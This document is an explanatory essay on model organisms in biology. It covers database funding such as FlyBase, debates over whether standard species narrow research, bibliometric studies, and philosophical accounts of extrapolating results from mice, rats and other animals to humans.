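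FlyBase, the main fly database, lost its grant in May 2025, when the NIH terminated its grants to Harvard University during the university's dispute with the Trump administration. The grant had supported FlyBase since 1992, as The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year but future remains in flux* reports. It was worth about $2 million a year and also paid the teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge.

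FlyBase (2025) described the consequences in a letter to its users. Harvard paid the staff there for a few months, then refused to continue and laid off all eight. The Cambridge team found money for one to two years from European fly researchers, the Wellcome Trust and its own university. The Indiana team found enough for one year. Part of it came from an NIH supplement to the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, which is at the same university and whose flies many people find through FlyBase.

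FlyBase had been collecting user fees through Harvard, but the termination stopped those as well. It asked laboratories for donations, but some could not legally donate their research grants, so it began setting up a system to invoice laboratories for access. According to DNA Science, about 4,000 laboratories use FlyBase. An equal share of $2 million a year would be $500 per laboratory, far less than most would spend to gather the same information themselves. But anyone can use a free database without paying, a problem fly researchers did not have to solve while FlyBase had a government grant.

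A federal judge struck down the freeze on Harvard's funding in September 2025, but The Harvard Crimson reported the following week that FlyBase had received nothing. In October, FlyBase (2025) still described the grant as terminated and said that service fees and gifts from individual biologists, foundations and the Genetics Society of America would keep the database running through the coming year. FlyBase hopes to finish joining the Alliance by 2028, more than a year after that money was due to run out.

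Stock centers seem to have been somewhat safer. ORIP, the NIH office that gave Bloomington its supplement, published a new strategic plan in late 2025 that puts resources for model organisms first among four priorities. The plan does not guarantee funding, however, and fly stocks need continuous upkeep.

*Arabidopsis* researchers faced a similar problem more than ten years earlier, when the NSF phased out its support for TAIR. The database moved to a nonprofit organization in 2013 and began selling subscriptions to universities and companies. It still operates and makes older data freely available, but readers without a subscription can view only a limited number of pages each month.

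## Whether standard organisms narrowed biology

Stock centers and databases make a few species much easier to study than the rest, and critics have argued for decades that this leads biologists to neglect questions those species cannot help them answer. Some critics complain that biologists study too few species, and others that the favored species give a distorted picture of life, which could be true even if thousands of papers on other organisms appeared every year. Publication counts can help settle the first complaint, but critics have to support the second with individual examples.

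### What a standard organism can hide

Jessica Bolker argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) that developmental biologists study a small, biased sample of species. They pick animals that grow fast, stay small and tolerate the laboratory. Such animals tend to have highly canalized development, meaning that the embryo reaches the same result despite disturbances in its genes or surroundings. Bolker expected standard species to be unusual for their own groups but similar to one another. A biologist who finds the same pattern in flies and worms may therefore mistake it for a general rule when it comes from choosing both animals for fast growth.

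The way flies form segments illustrates her point. A fly egg hatches about a day after it is laid, and the embryo marks out all its segments at nearly the same time. Beetles, grasshoppers and many other insects mark out the front segments first, then add the others one by one at the rear. A geneticist who knew only the fly could easily have mistaken its fast method for the usual one.

Constant laboratory conditions can also hide how organisms respond to their surroundings, an objection that the developmental biologist Scott Gilbert has raised against the standard species. The European map butterfly, for example, has two adult forms so different that Linnaeus described them as separate species. Caterpillars that grow up in the long days of early summer become black-and-white adults, while those that grow up as the days shorten spend the winter as pupae and emerge orange in spring. A geneticist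 who kept the laboratory lights on for sixteen hours a day would see only the black-and-white form and could study its wing color for years without learning that day length affects it.

Some researchers are trying to make laboratory conditions more natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical researchers have exposed laboratory mice to more microbes, and neuroscientists have given their animals more natural tasks. The entry also cites Nemati (2026), who objects that natural tasks need new standard equipment and methods, so experimenters still decide which behaviors an animal can show. It is also hard to know which natural conditions to restore, because biologists know very little about the wild lives of many model organisms, as *The Natural History of Model Organisms* notes.

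A species is of little use for studying a trait it lacks. Before Morgan took up flies, he was an authority on regeneration and published a book on it in 1901. He had cut planarians into ever smaller pieces and reported that a fragment 1/279 the size of the worm could grow into a new one. But an adult fly cannot regrow a leg, and *C. elegans* cannot regrow its head, so the geneticists who followed Morgan had little reason to study regeneration. Zebrafish, another standard species, can regrow fins and damaged heart muscle, but many biologists who study regeneration still prefer planarians or the axolotl, a salamander that regrows whole legs.

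Research tools can influence which questions researchers choose, even when a species has the trait under study. *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* (Farris, 2020) suggests that some researchers fit their interests to what they can do with a genetic model organism instead of choosing a species to suit the question. For example, once researchers could disable chosen genes in mice, they could much more easily test whether a particular gene affects memory. The method helped much less with studying how an animal's upbringing affects its memory. Both questions are worth asking, but a young researcher could expect faster results from the genetic question.

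Biologists can get around all these limits by changing organisms, as Beadle and Dobzhansky did, but they have to notice the limits first.

### How organisms divide disciplines

The philosopher Richard Burian extended the argument in two articles in 1992 and 1993, proposing that the choice of organism affects the boundaries between disciplines. People who work on the same species learn the same techniques, read the same papers and train one another's students. They can easily lose touch with people who study a related problem in another species. Beadle and Ephrussi encountered such a boundary when they found that embryologists and geneticists studied few of the same animals.

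Duffy, García-Robledo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Systems in Ecology, Evolution, and Behavior*, cite Burian's point that access and resources influence which organisms biologists study. They add that biologists also follow their mentors, colleagues and earlier research. This copying can spread the same bias through a whole field, whereas the biases of thousands of independent choices might partly cancel out.

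The case for studying a variety of animals is easy to make in neuroscience. Besides Hodgkin and Huxley's squid, Farris cites Keffer Hartline's work on vision in the horseshoe crab and Eric Kandel's on learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Both scientists won Nobel Prizes for this work. Hartline found that when light strikes one part of the crab's eye, neighboring parts respond less, which sharpens the contrast at edges. Similar processes occur in vertebrate eyes. Farris emphasizes neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behavior. Neuroethologists look for animals unusually good at the task being studied, such as barn owls, which can locate a mouse in the dark by sound.

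But a list of Nobel Prizes includes only the successes. Physiologists have also studied unusual animals, such as the python with its shrinking intestine, whose mechanisms did not carry over to other species. The list is good evidence that unusual animals can lead to important discoveries, but it does not show how often they do.

Evolutionary developmental biologists, who study how changes in development produce new body forms, have a stronger reason to study many species. To tell when a trait arose, they must compare its forms in different branches of the family tree. In *Sequencing Disparity in the Genomic Era*, David, Wilson and Halanych give the central nerve cord as an example. Similar patterns of gene activity in flies, vertebrates and a marine worm had led biologists to think the cord evolved once, in a common ancestor of most animals. In 2018 researchers examined more groups and found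 differences that more experiments on flies could not have revealed. Even close relatives had different arrangements, which suggested that nerve cords evolved several times.

Researchers disagree about which species to add. Because money is limited, Jenner and Wills, in *The choice of model organisms in evo-devo*, urge biologists to pick species that illustrate neglected themes in the field. They also warn against assuming that an animal resembles a distant ancestor just because its lineage branched off early, since that lineage has had as much time to change as any other. *Model species in evo-devo* (Bolker, 2014) describes standard and newer species as complementary, with the choice depending on the research question.

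Ralf Sommer made the roundworm *Pristionchus pacificus* into a laboratory animal for comparison with *C. elegans*. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* summarizes his view that the field needs a small number of standardized species with good tools. He has a point, because biologists who can disable any gene in two worm species can test an explanation for how the species differ, though they may not know how widely it applies. Knowing one gene in each of fifty species would let them describe the differences, but they would struggle to explain them.

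Duffy and colleagues open their article with Monod's line about *E. coli* and the elephant, followed by the microbiologist Eduardo Groisman's reply, "But not for Salmonella". They count some places as model systems, including a long-studied forest plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, because ecologists want to study an organism's surroundings as well as the organism. They admit that ecologists have biases too, since ecologists tend to choose islands and marked plots, where there is less unwanted variation.

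### Counting organisms in the literature

Biologists and historians have tried to measure how concentrated research has become. The developmental biologist Jamie Davies counted papers by genus, the group one level above species, in *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* (2007). Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen studied the journal *Genetics* as part of their work on publication trends. Erick Peirson and his colleagues used a far larger sample in *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017). Farris studied neuroscience and behavior research in the United States.

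| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies | 4,615 papers from 14 journals of developmental biology in 1965, 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005 | Papers on each genus | 287 genera, with no clear gap between model organisms and the rest |
| Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen | Articles in *Genetics*, 1960–2010 | Non-model species' share of articles and of diversity | In 2010, 25% of articles but 75% of diversity |
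| Peirson and colleagues | 817,239 publications | Model organisms' share of use | Fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s |
| Farris | US neuroscience papers on insects, 1990–2017 | Papers on *Drosophila* and on all other insects | *Drosophila* rose from 65% in 1997 to 87% in 2017 |

Jamie Davies found that the number of papers on a genus roughly follows a formula:

papers = 2,031 × rank^(−1.5)

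Genera can be ranked by number of papers, with the most-studied genus at rank 1. One formula for this ranking gives a genus with twice the rank number of another about 35 percent as many papers. Davies reasoned that if biologists treated model organisms as a separate class, the number of papers should drop sharply after the last of them. He found a smooth decline instead and concluded that any line between model organisms and the rest is arbitrary.

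The formula fits poorly for the most-studied organisms. It predicts 2,031 papers on the mouse, 391 on the chicken and 254 on *Xenopus*, but the actual counts were 1,241, 471 and 377. Even if the number of papers declines smoothly from one organism to the next, it declines steeply. The mouse and the fly accounted for two fifths of the papers, and the seven leading genera for more than two thirds. Davies makes a good case that no natural boundary separates model organisms from the rest, but his figures do not show that developmental biologists spread their attention widely.

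Davies also tested whether organisms become more popular because they are already popular. If new papers were more likely to concern organisms that already had more papers, the leading organisms should have stayed in the same order. Instead, the chicken and the rat rose and then declined, while the fly and the zebrafish overtook established animals, perhaps because a few laboratories had carried out large genetic screens on them. Davies suggests that biologists also switch organisms when they solve a problem or find a better animal for studying it. An early lead in stocks and databases therefore does not guarantee that an organism will stay popular.

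The figures for *Genetics* are consistent because a small share of articles can cover most of the species. If a journal publishes 75 articles on 8 model organisms and 25 articles on 24 other species, the other species make up three quarters of the species but only a quarter of the articles. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* reports that the journal's articles were split about evenly between model organisms and other species in the 1960s and 1970s. The journal's overall diversity was nonetheless about the same in 2010 as in 1960. Geneticists had concentrated most of their articles on fewer organisms, while a minority worked on a growing number of others.

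*New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* (Peirson, 2017), a post about a study by Peirson's group, describes the diversity of organisms in biomedical research as rising since 1975, with a slowdown in the 1990s that may have had to do with funding. The group disagreed with critics who thought a handful of species had taken over the field, but suggested that NIH-funded researchers may use a considerably narrower range of organisms than biomedical researchers in general.

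Farris found that neuroscience papers on insects other than *Drosophila* declined in number as well as in share. US laboratories published 28 in 1997 and 16 in 2017, while papers on *Drosophila* rose from 53 to 106. The growth in *Drosophila* papers alone would have lowered the other insects' share from 35 to 21 percent. The loss of 12 papers on other insects lowered it further, to 13 percent.

### Why the counts disagree

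These results can all be true, because the studies measured different things. Peirson's sample covers biomedicine broadly, so growth in one field can offset concentration in another. *Genetics* publishes work by researchers who need organisms they can cross, and Farris chose a field with a long tradition of studying unusual animals. Jamie Davies left journals of evolutionary developmental biology out of his main count because he thought they would favor his conclusion, but adding them for 2005 hardly changed his curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the overall trend and the one in *Genetics* may not hold in the particular fields that critics worry about.

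The choice of species list can also create or remove a trend. Farris counts only the mouse, fly, zebrafish and *C. elegans* as genetic model organisms, and excludes the rat, chicken and *Xenopus* because they lacked the same genetic tools. US neuroscience papers with the mouse in the title increased between 1995 and 2017, while those with the rat declined. A researcher who switches from rats to mice increases the measured share of research on model organisms under her list, but not under the NIH list, which includes both species.

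Broad categories also hide such changes. Plants kept a fairly steady share of the articles in *Genetics* over the past century. But *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS* found that nearly all the early plant articles were about maize, while *Arabidopsis* accounted for almost half of the mentions of plants in the last decade covered.

In Farris's figures, NSF awards in neuroscience and behavior fell from 200 in 1997 to 70 in 2017, while the share for her four genetic model organisms, including mice and flies, rose from 17 to almost 28 percent. The number of awards for those organisms still fell, from about 34 to 20. Their share rose because awards for all other work, including computer modeling, fell much faster, from about 166 to 50.

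Searches can also miss the organism. Farris counted papers on the most popular species by their titles, but authors often leave the species out of the title. *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* looked at 96 articles published in *Cell* in early 2012. Only 13 named the species in the title, and 37 named it in neither the title nor the abstract. Farris checked a sample of mouse papers from each of three years and found similar error rates, so her trend for mice is more reliable than her totals. Grant searches have the same weakness. *The Allied Genetics Conference 2016* reports that a keyword search had suggested a drop in fly funding, but the NIH found none when it later checked its records.

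The number of papers is also a poor measure of the amount of research. Biologists publish a fairly steady number of papers on fission yeast, about 500 a year, but *Model organism databases* reports that each paper now contains more results than in the 1970s and 1980s, when a typical one might describe a single gene. A steady count can therefore hide growing knowledge, and the gap between well-studied and little-studied species may be wider than paper counts indicate.

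The counts are even weaker evidence about causes. Farris found that US neuroscientists began publishing less on non-standard organisms before the NSF and NIH shifted their grants, so she thinks researchers, or perhaps reviewers and editors, started the change and funders reinforced it. Peirson's group thought funding might have played a larger role. In other countries, Farris found no significant decline in papers on non-standard insects or fish, though the result for fish narrowly missed the usual threshold. This makes it harder to attribute the US decline to the appeal of new genetic tools alone, because researchers elsewhere could use them too.

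Publication counts cannot include studies that nobody proposed. Beadle and Dobzhansky left a record because they changed organisms and published what they found. A student who wanted to study hearing in crickets but joined a mouse laboratory because it had a paid position would appear in the data only as another mouse researcher. Farris warns that biologists may not pursue questions they cannot adapt to a genetic model organism. She is probably right, but nobody knows how many questions have gone unpursued for this reason or how many would have been worth asking.

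### Whether cheaper tools widened the choice

In 2007 Jamie Davies thought biology could go one of two ways. If funders limited sequencing and databases to a few species, even someone looking for the best animal for a problem would keep choosing those species, because the data made them easier to study. If sequencing became cheap enough for almost any species, research would remain varied. Many biologists expected the second outcome. In *Are we there yet?* (2008), Abzhanov, Extavour and colleagues wrote that cheaper sequencing and new ways to disable genes were making it much easier to develop new laboratory species. The geneticist John Werren told The Scientist that genomics had brought a "democratization" of model systems.

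David and colleagues tested this expectation with 1.8 million entries from a public archive of DNA and RNA sequencing, all for non-human organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The number of species sequenced in a year rose from 453 in 2010 to 9,696 in 2018, but researchers also spread their work less evenly across species. The study's measure of evenness runs from 0 to 1. With two species, it is 1 if each has half the entries and about 0.47 if one has 90 percent.

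The study also reports that the most-sequenced 1 percent of species increased their share of entries from 49.7 percent in 2010 to 80.4 percent in 2017. This comparison exaggerates the change. The top 1 percent meant four or five of 453 species in 2010 and 97 of 9,696 in 2017, and a larger group can have a larger share without any one species becoming more dominant. Each sequenced sample also counts separately, so one large mouse project can add hundreds of entries.

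The mouse's lead is harder to dismiss. It had 28.9 percent of all entries, compared with about 16 percent for the other twelve species on the NIH list combined, and of the thirteen, only its share rose significantly. The shares of the fly and *C. elegans* fell most. Cheap sequencing let biologists study thousands more species in little depth, while much of the additional work was on the mouse.

Sequencing has since reached many more species. In 2025 the Earth BioGenome Project, which aims to sequence all known species whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi, reported about 3,500 high-quality genomes by the end of 2024. That is roughly 0.2 percent of the named species in these groups, and the project set a target of 150,000 species within about four years. Researchers can now also use artificial intelligence to compare the genes and traits of candidate species with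 those of the species they want to understand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 entry. This could help them find a suitable but little-studied animal, although it works best for species with plenty of data.

Gene editing has also made a first experiment in a new species easier. The main method, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. A researcher who knows the sequence can often disable a gene this way without a large collection of mutants. In 2025, researchers at the University of Bayreuth in Germany reported editing genes in a house spider. They injected the editing mixture into unfertilized females and then mated them. Disabling one gene produced young without eyes, and inserting another produced spiders that spun silk with a red glow.

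Even with faster gene editing, researchers must still wait for animals to breed. As with knockout mice, the first edited animal usually carries the change in only some of its cells, so breeding embryos with two altered copies takes about two generations, or three weeks in flies. *Fast cycling culture of the annelid model Platynereis dumerilii* (2023) calls the length of the life cycle a significant obstacle and gives generation times of about two months for one leech species and six to twelve months for the common earthworm. Two generations would therefore take about four months in the leech and one to two years in the earthworm.

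The new tools have made it cheaper to start studying an unfamiliar species, but researchers still have to keep the animals alive, store edited lines and share what they learn. It is too early to say how much the range of research has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry published in July 2026 cites publication counts that end in the 2010s.

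## When results from a standard organism hold for other species

Studying so few species would matter less if the results held for other species. Extrapolation is the inference that what holds in the system studied also holds in another. A biologist who finds a mechanism in mice can conclude that humans have it too only if the two species are alike in the relevant respects. To know that, she seems to need the knowledge of the human mechanism that she hoped to get from the mouse. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains. *Models and mechanisms* adds that any solution must work with limited information about the target species and allow for differences between the two species that affect the result.

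### Four views of what justifies the inference

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, treat a model organism as a sample from a wider class of living things. They contrast it with a mathematical model, such as the equations Vito Volterra wrote in the 1920s for predator and prey numbers in the Adriatic. Volterra chose what went into his equations and could check those features against real fisheries. Nobody designed the fly to resemble other animals, so biologists need some other reason to think it does.

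Levy and Currie think that when a result from a standard organism holds for other species, the reason is usually common descent. If several related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and its other descendants have probably kept it. Biologists use the same reasoning for animals they cannot study directly. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, so in 2010 Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated it from smaller squid in the same family. They concluded that the animal needs little food and probably ambushes its prey instead of chasing it.

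Marcel Weber puts more weight on shared causal mechanisms and treats common descent as the main evidence for them. His clearest case is the genetic code. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to assign the 64 three-letter RNA sequences to twenty amino acids and a stop signal, so two species would almost never arrive at the same code independently. A change to the code would also alter many proteins at once and usually kill the organism. Biologists can therefore infer the code of a species they have never tested without circular reasoning. For most mechanisms they have no argument this strong, so they look for similar DNA sequences, as they did with the homeobox.

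Ankeny and Leonelli object that such accounts leave out what scientists do with an organism. They argue that an organism can plausibly represent something else only if a research community accepts it as a serious tool and it fits the community's questions, methods and existing knowledge. Their example is research on alcoholism, for which mice look unpromising because they drink little alcohol if they can have water instead. Researchers made the mouse acceptable by agreeing on conditions for the experiments. Criteria published in 1979 required the animals to drink the alcohol themselves, in amounts large enough to affect them, and for its effects rather than its taste or calories. The animals also had to be willing to work for it and to become tolerant and dependent. Ankeny and Leonelli concede that others may see this as an ad hoc way to keep a genetic research program going.

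Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, builds on their account but sets a stricter requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks researchers must justify each inference from a particular property of the animal to a particular property of the target, rather than rely on the organism's general reputation.

The philosophers Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025) argue in *Representing with model organisms* that an organism carries models but is not itself a model. Researchers make these models by picking out a part or process and interpreting it. Their *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* concludes that representational scope, the range of species a model is meant to cover, belongs to each model rather than to the organism. Models of how mice sense with their whiskers are meant to cover all mammals except humans, the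 platypus and the echidnas, which have no such whiskers. Many mouse models of disease are meant to cover only humans.

### A drug that failed in rats

The history of statins can be interpreted differently under these views. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to make it. Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated the first statin, compactin, in 1972. It worked well in mammalian cell cultures but had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and Sankyo nearly abandoned it.

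*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts how Endo got permission to keep studying compactin. He found that the rat liver makes more of the enzyme in response to the drug, which cancels its effect. The drug should work in species that do not compensate in this way, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Sankyo later stopped developing compactin because of reported tumors in dogs on very high doses, but doctors now prescribe related statins to millions of people.

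Suppose a researcher has only the cell cultures and the failed rat experiment. The philosophers did not write about her case, but their views imply different next steps:

| View | Advice after the rat experiment |
|---|---|
| Levy and Currie | Test monkeys, and enough other mammals to see whether the rat is an exception |
| Weber | Find out what the rat liver does with the drug, and whether the human liver does the same |
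| Ankeny and Leonelli | Ask why colleagues trust the rat for this purpose, and what would persuade them to accept another animal |
| Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda | Treat the blocked enzyme and the unchanged blood cholesterol as separate results, each with its own range of species |

A researcher who reasons from common descent by considering only how closely two species are related would get the wrong answer here. Rodents are closer relatives of humans than dogs are, so she would trust the rat over the dog. Levy and Currie's two-step inference works better once she has tested several species. If dogs and monkeys respond and rats do not, the simplest history is that their common ancestor responded and the rat's lineage changed. Humans, as close relatives of monkeys, probably respond too.

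Similar DNA could also have misled her, because rats and humans have much the same enzyme but differ in how the liver controls its amount. For such cases, Steel suggests a method he calls comparative process tracing. The researcher looks for a step that the drug's effect must pass through and where the two species are likely to differ, then compares the species from that step onward. This avoids the circle because she does not need to know the whole human mechanism in advance. Endo's work on the liver came close to this method.

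Ankeny and Leonelli's view is the least useful for predicting what will happen in humans. Researchers at Sankyo thought the rat was a plausible model and were misled. Ankeny and Leonelli could reply that they never claimed their view would predict this, since they say a community may accept a model before it has much evidence. Their account does help explain why Sankyo tested a cholesterol drug on rats first, and why Endo had to persuade people as well as run experiments.

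Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's advice would have prevented the most serious mistake, which was to conclude from the drug's failure in rats that it did not work. Dogs also support their point. They respond to compactin much as humans do, yet early researchers found that feeding them cholesterol did not readily clog their arteries, as it did in rabbits. Whether the dog is a good model of human heart disease therefore depends on which part of the disease a researcher is studying. But their advice does not tell her how far each result extends, and they acknowledge that she still needs evidence about ancestry or mechanisms to judge that.

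### One set of data, two conclusions

Mice are the hardest test of extrapolation because medical researchers want them to predict what will happen in one species, humans. Bolker calls an animal used this way a surrogate, in contrast to an exemplar, which represents a larger group. Zebrafish can be an exemplar of how vertebrate embryos develop even if they differ from humans in many details, but a surrogate has to respond to a treatment as the patient would.

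In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues published *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They wanted to know why nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs against severe inflammation had failed. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from patients with serious injuries or burns and from healthy volunteers given a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared the results with those from Black 6 mice given similar injuries, burns or doses of toxin. Two years later, Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalyzed the same data and published *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*.

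| | Seok and colleagues | Takao and Miyakawa |
|---|---|---|
| Genes compared | Those that changed in humans, about 4,900 | Only those that changed in both humans and mice |
| Correlation between species | R² of 0.0 to 0.1 | Spearman coefficient of 0.43 to 0.68 |
| Genes that changed in the same direction | 47–61% | 77–93% |

The two groups also used different statistics, which exaggerates the contrast. Seok's group reported R², the square of an ordinary correlation coefficient, while Takao and Miyakawa reported Spearman coefficients, which measure correlation between ranks. Squaring the Spearman coefficients gives roughly 0.18 to 0.46, still well above what Seok's group found. Human responses to injury and to burns had an R² of about 0.9.

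Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of genes. Suppose that 1,000 genes change in patients and that 200 of them also change in mice, 170 in the same direction. Takao and Miyakawa's method would use only those 200 genes and give 85 percent agreement. Seok's method would use all 1,000. The other 800 genes do not respond in mice, but small random variations make them appear to go up or down, so about 400 would match the human direction by chance. That gives 170 + 400 = 570 matches, or 57 percent. Both figures describe the same mice and fall within the published ranges.

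Seok's group replied that Takao and Miyakawa had excluded most of the human response by leaving out genes that did not change in mice. That is true, but the selection cannot explain all the agreement. If the two responses were unrelated, only about half of the genes that change in both species would change in the same direction. Mice and humans evidently share part of the response to severe inflammation, and mice lack much of the rest.

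A mouse researcher needs a third percentage, the share of genes changed in her mice that change the same way in patients. In this example, if 500 genes changed in the mice, that share would be 170 genes, or 34 percent. She could not raise her odds by applying Takao and Miyakawa's filter, because she would need the human data first, which puts her back in the extrapolator's circle.

The comparison also had weaknesses unrelated to the choice of genes. Seok's group used only one inbred mouse strain. Human blood normally has more neutrophils than lymphocytes, while mouse blood has more lymphocytes, so some differences in gene activity may reflect the mix of white blood cells. The patients varied in age, received intensive care, and took far longer to recover than the mice. Gene activity in blood is also at best indirect evidence about whether a drug that helps mice will help people.

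### Mice with natural microbes

Some of the differences between mice and humans may come from how laboratories keep mice. Breeders exclude common infections to keep mice healthy and experiments comparable, so a laboratory mouse may never have had an infection, whereas an adult human has had dozens.

In 2016 Lalit Beura, David Masopust and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared the immune systems of laboratory mice, pet-shop mice and people. Laboratory mice had few of the memory T cells that build up after infections, especially in tissues such as the gut lining, which made them more like human newborns than human adults. When the researchers housed laboratory mice with pet-shop mice, about a fifth of the laboratory mice died from infections they caught. The survivors gained many more memory T cells, their gene activity moved closer to that of adult humans, and they became better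 at fighting the bacterium *Listeria*.

Researchers have also added microbes in more controlled ways. Tiffany Reese and colleagues infected laboratory mice with two herpesviruses, influenza and a parasitic worm, one after another, and the animals then responded differently to a yellow fever vaccine. Stephan Rosshart, Barbara Rehermann and colleagues gave laboratory mice the gut bacteria of wild mice. When they infected these mice with influenza, 92 percent survived, compared with 17 percent of mice with ordinary laboratory bacteria.

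These experiments made the immune system look more human, but drug developers need to know whether the animals respond to drugs more like humans. Rosshart and colleagues tested this in 2019 with mice they called wildlings. They implanted Black 6 embryos in wild mice, so the young had standard genes but grew up with wild microbes. The team chose two treatments that had worked in laboratory mice but failed in people.

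One treatment was an antibody like TGN1412, which activates T cells through a receptor called CD28. In 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six developed a violent immune reaction and needed intensive care, though they survived. The outer part of the receptor is identical in humans and monkeys. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reports that the difference probably arose because the human cells behind the reaction carry CD28 and the equivalent monkey cells do not. In ordinary laboratory mice, the similar antibody increased the number of T cells that calm the immune system. In wildlings it did not, and it set off an inflammatory response closer to that of the volunteers.

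The other treatment blocks TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation. It saved laboratory mice from a lethal dose of bacterial toxin but did not save wildlings, and similar drugs had failed in trials in patients with septic shock.

In both cases the drug response came closer to the human one. But two cases are few, and the researchers picked them because they already knew the human outcome. Both treatments had failed in humans, so an animal in which every treatment failed would also have matched these results. A better test would use wildlings to predict the results of unfinished trials, including some in which the drug turns out to work.

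In 2023 a group that included Rosshart found that wildlings still developed strong allergic inflammation, which does not fit many immunologists' suspicion that people develop allergies partly because they meet too few microbes in childhood. Pet-shop mice carry different infections from one shipment to the next, so laboratories that use them bring back some of the variation that breeders spent decades removing.

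### Why so few treatments reach approval

Critics of animal research often cite the small share of treatments that go on to help patients. In 2024 Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Half of the treatments tested in animals reached a human study, 40 percent reached a randomized controlled trial and 5 percent reached regulatory approval, which typically took ten years.

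The same review found fairly good agreement between animal and human results. Where both existed, positive animal results matched positive human results about 86 percent of the time. This is compatible with the 5 percent approval rate because researchers take the most promising treatments into humans first, and a positive result in a small early trial is much easier to achieve than approval. Ineichen's group suspected that weak study designs produced some of the positive results in both animals and early human trials.

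The approval rate is a poor measure of the animals because it depends heavily on what researchers test in them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate treatments would really work in patients, and that an animal test passes 80 percent of those and rejects 80 percent of the others:

| | Work in patients | Do not work | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 50 | 950 | |
| Pass the animal test | 40 | 190 | 17% |

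More than four fifths of the treatments that pass the test will still fail, even though the test has more than tripled the success rate from 5 percent. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates worked, the same test on the same animals would pass 160 good treatments and 160 bad ones, for a success rate of 50 percent. Researchers who study poorly understood diseases, such as Alzheimer's, probably start with a smaller share of good candidates, so their mice will look worse even if the mice are just as informative.

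Treatments also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. Companies drop drugs because they run out of money or see no market, and recent treatments have not had ten years to reach approval. When a treatment fails because the original animal experiment had too few mice or no random assignment, a better species would not have helped. The rate also leaves out an unknown number of drugs that would have worked in people but that researchers abandoned after animal tests. Compactin was nearly one of them.

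### New US rules on animal studies

US agencies began to reduce their reliance on animals in 2025. In 2022 Congress had removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals, but companies kept running the tests because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected the data. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, the class of drugs that included TGN1412, and later for other drugs. It aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. In December it published draft guidance that would let developers of many such antibodies shorten or skip the usual long toxicity studies in monkeys.

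The NIH announced in April 2025 that it would prioritize research methods based on human biology, and set up an office to develop and test them. In July it said it would no longer issue funding calls restricted to animal models. Researchers can still apply for grants for animal work.

Both agencies argued that animals often predict human responses poorly, and the FDA noted that more than 90 percent of drugs that look safe and effective in animals are never approved. The FDA also expected lower costs, faster development and less animal use. The cost and welfare reasons don't depend on the 90 percent figure, which has the same weakness as Ineichen's 5 percent. The argument is stronger for antibodies because it concerns a specific mechanism. Many antibodies bind only to human proteins, and an animal's immune system may attack them as foreign, so a monkey study can reveal little about what a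 patient will experience.

The main alternatives are human cells, miniature tissues grown from them, and computer models. Researchers who use these still have to extrapolate from a dish or a program to a whole person. Cell cultures were a better guide than rats to what compactin could do. But standard tests on human blood cells did not reveal the danger of TGN1412 before its trial, and researchers reproduced the reaction in cells only after changing how they presented the antibody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the paradox that scientists will be able to do without animals once they understand most of the basic mechanisms of biology, but will need a great many animals to reach that point.

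### Where extrapolation has worked

Extrapolation has worked best for processes that almost every cell depends on, as Monod's remark about the elephant suggests. Levy and Currie explain that the more basic a mechanism is, the less evolution can change it without harming the organism. The argument is weaker for bacteria, which often pick up genes from unrelated species, so biologists can infer less about them from common ancestry.

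Biologists have also generalized successfully when they had detailed evidence from one species and rough evidence from many. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out the nerve impulse in squid, and physiologists already knew that changing sodium and potassium levels had similar effects in cuttlefish, crustaceans, frogs, algae and the hearts of mammals. Levy and Currie call this circumstantial evidence. It gave Hodgkin and Huxley a reason, independent of the squid, to expect that all these cells work like the squid's axon. It did not prove that they do, and Hodgkin and Huxley said only that the basic mechanism "may be the same".

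Agreement among species that differ from one another can also support extending a result to others. In 1913 the pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow reported that rabbits fed cholesterol developed clogged arteries. Rabbits eat plants, so the effect might have been peculiar to an animal that doesn't normally eat cholesterol. Later researchers got the same result in many other species, and each success made it less likely that the effect depended on the peculiarities of one species. Large studies of people then found the same link between cholesterol and heart disease. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* stresses that the exceptions matter too, since a researcher who finds out why one species does not respond knows what to check for in humans.

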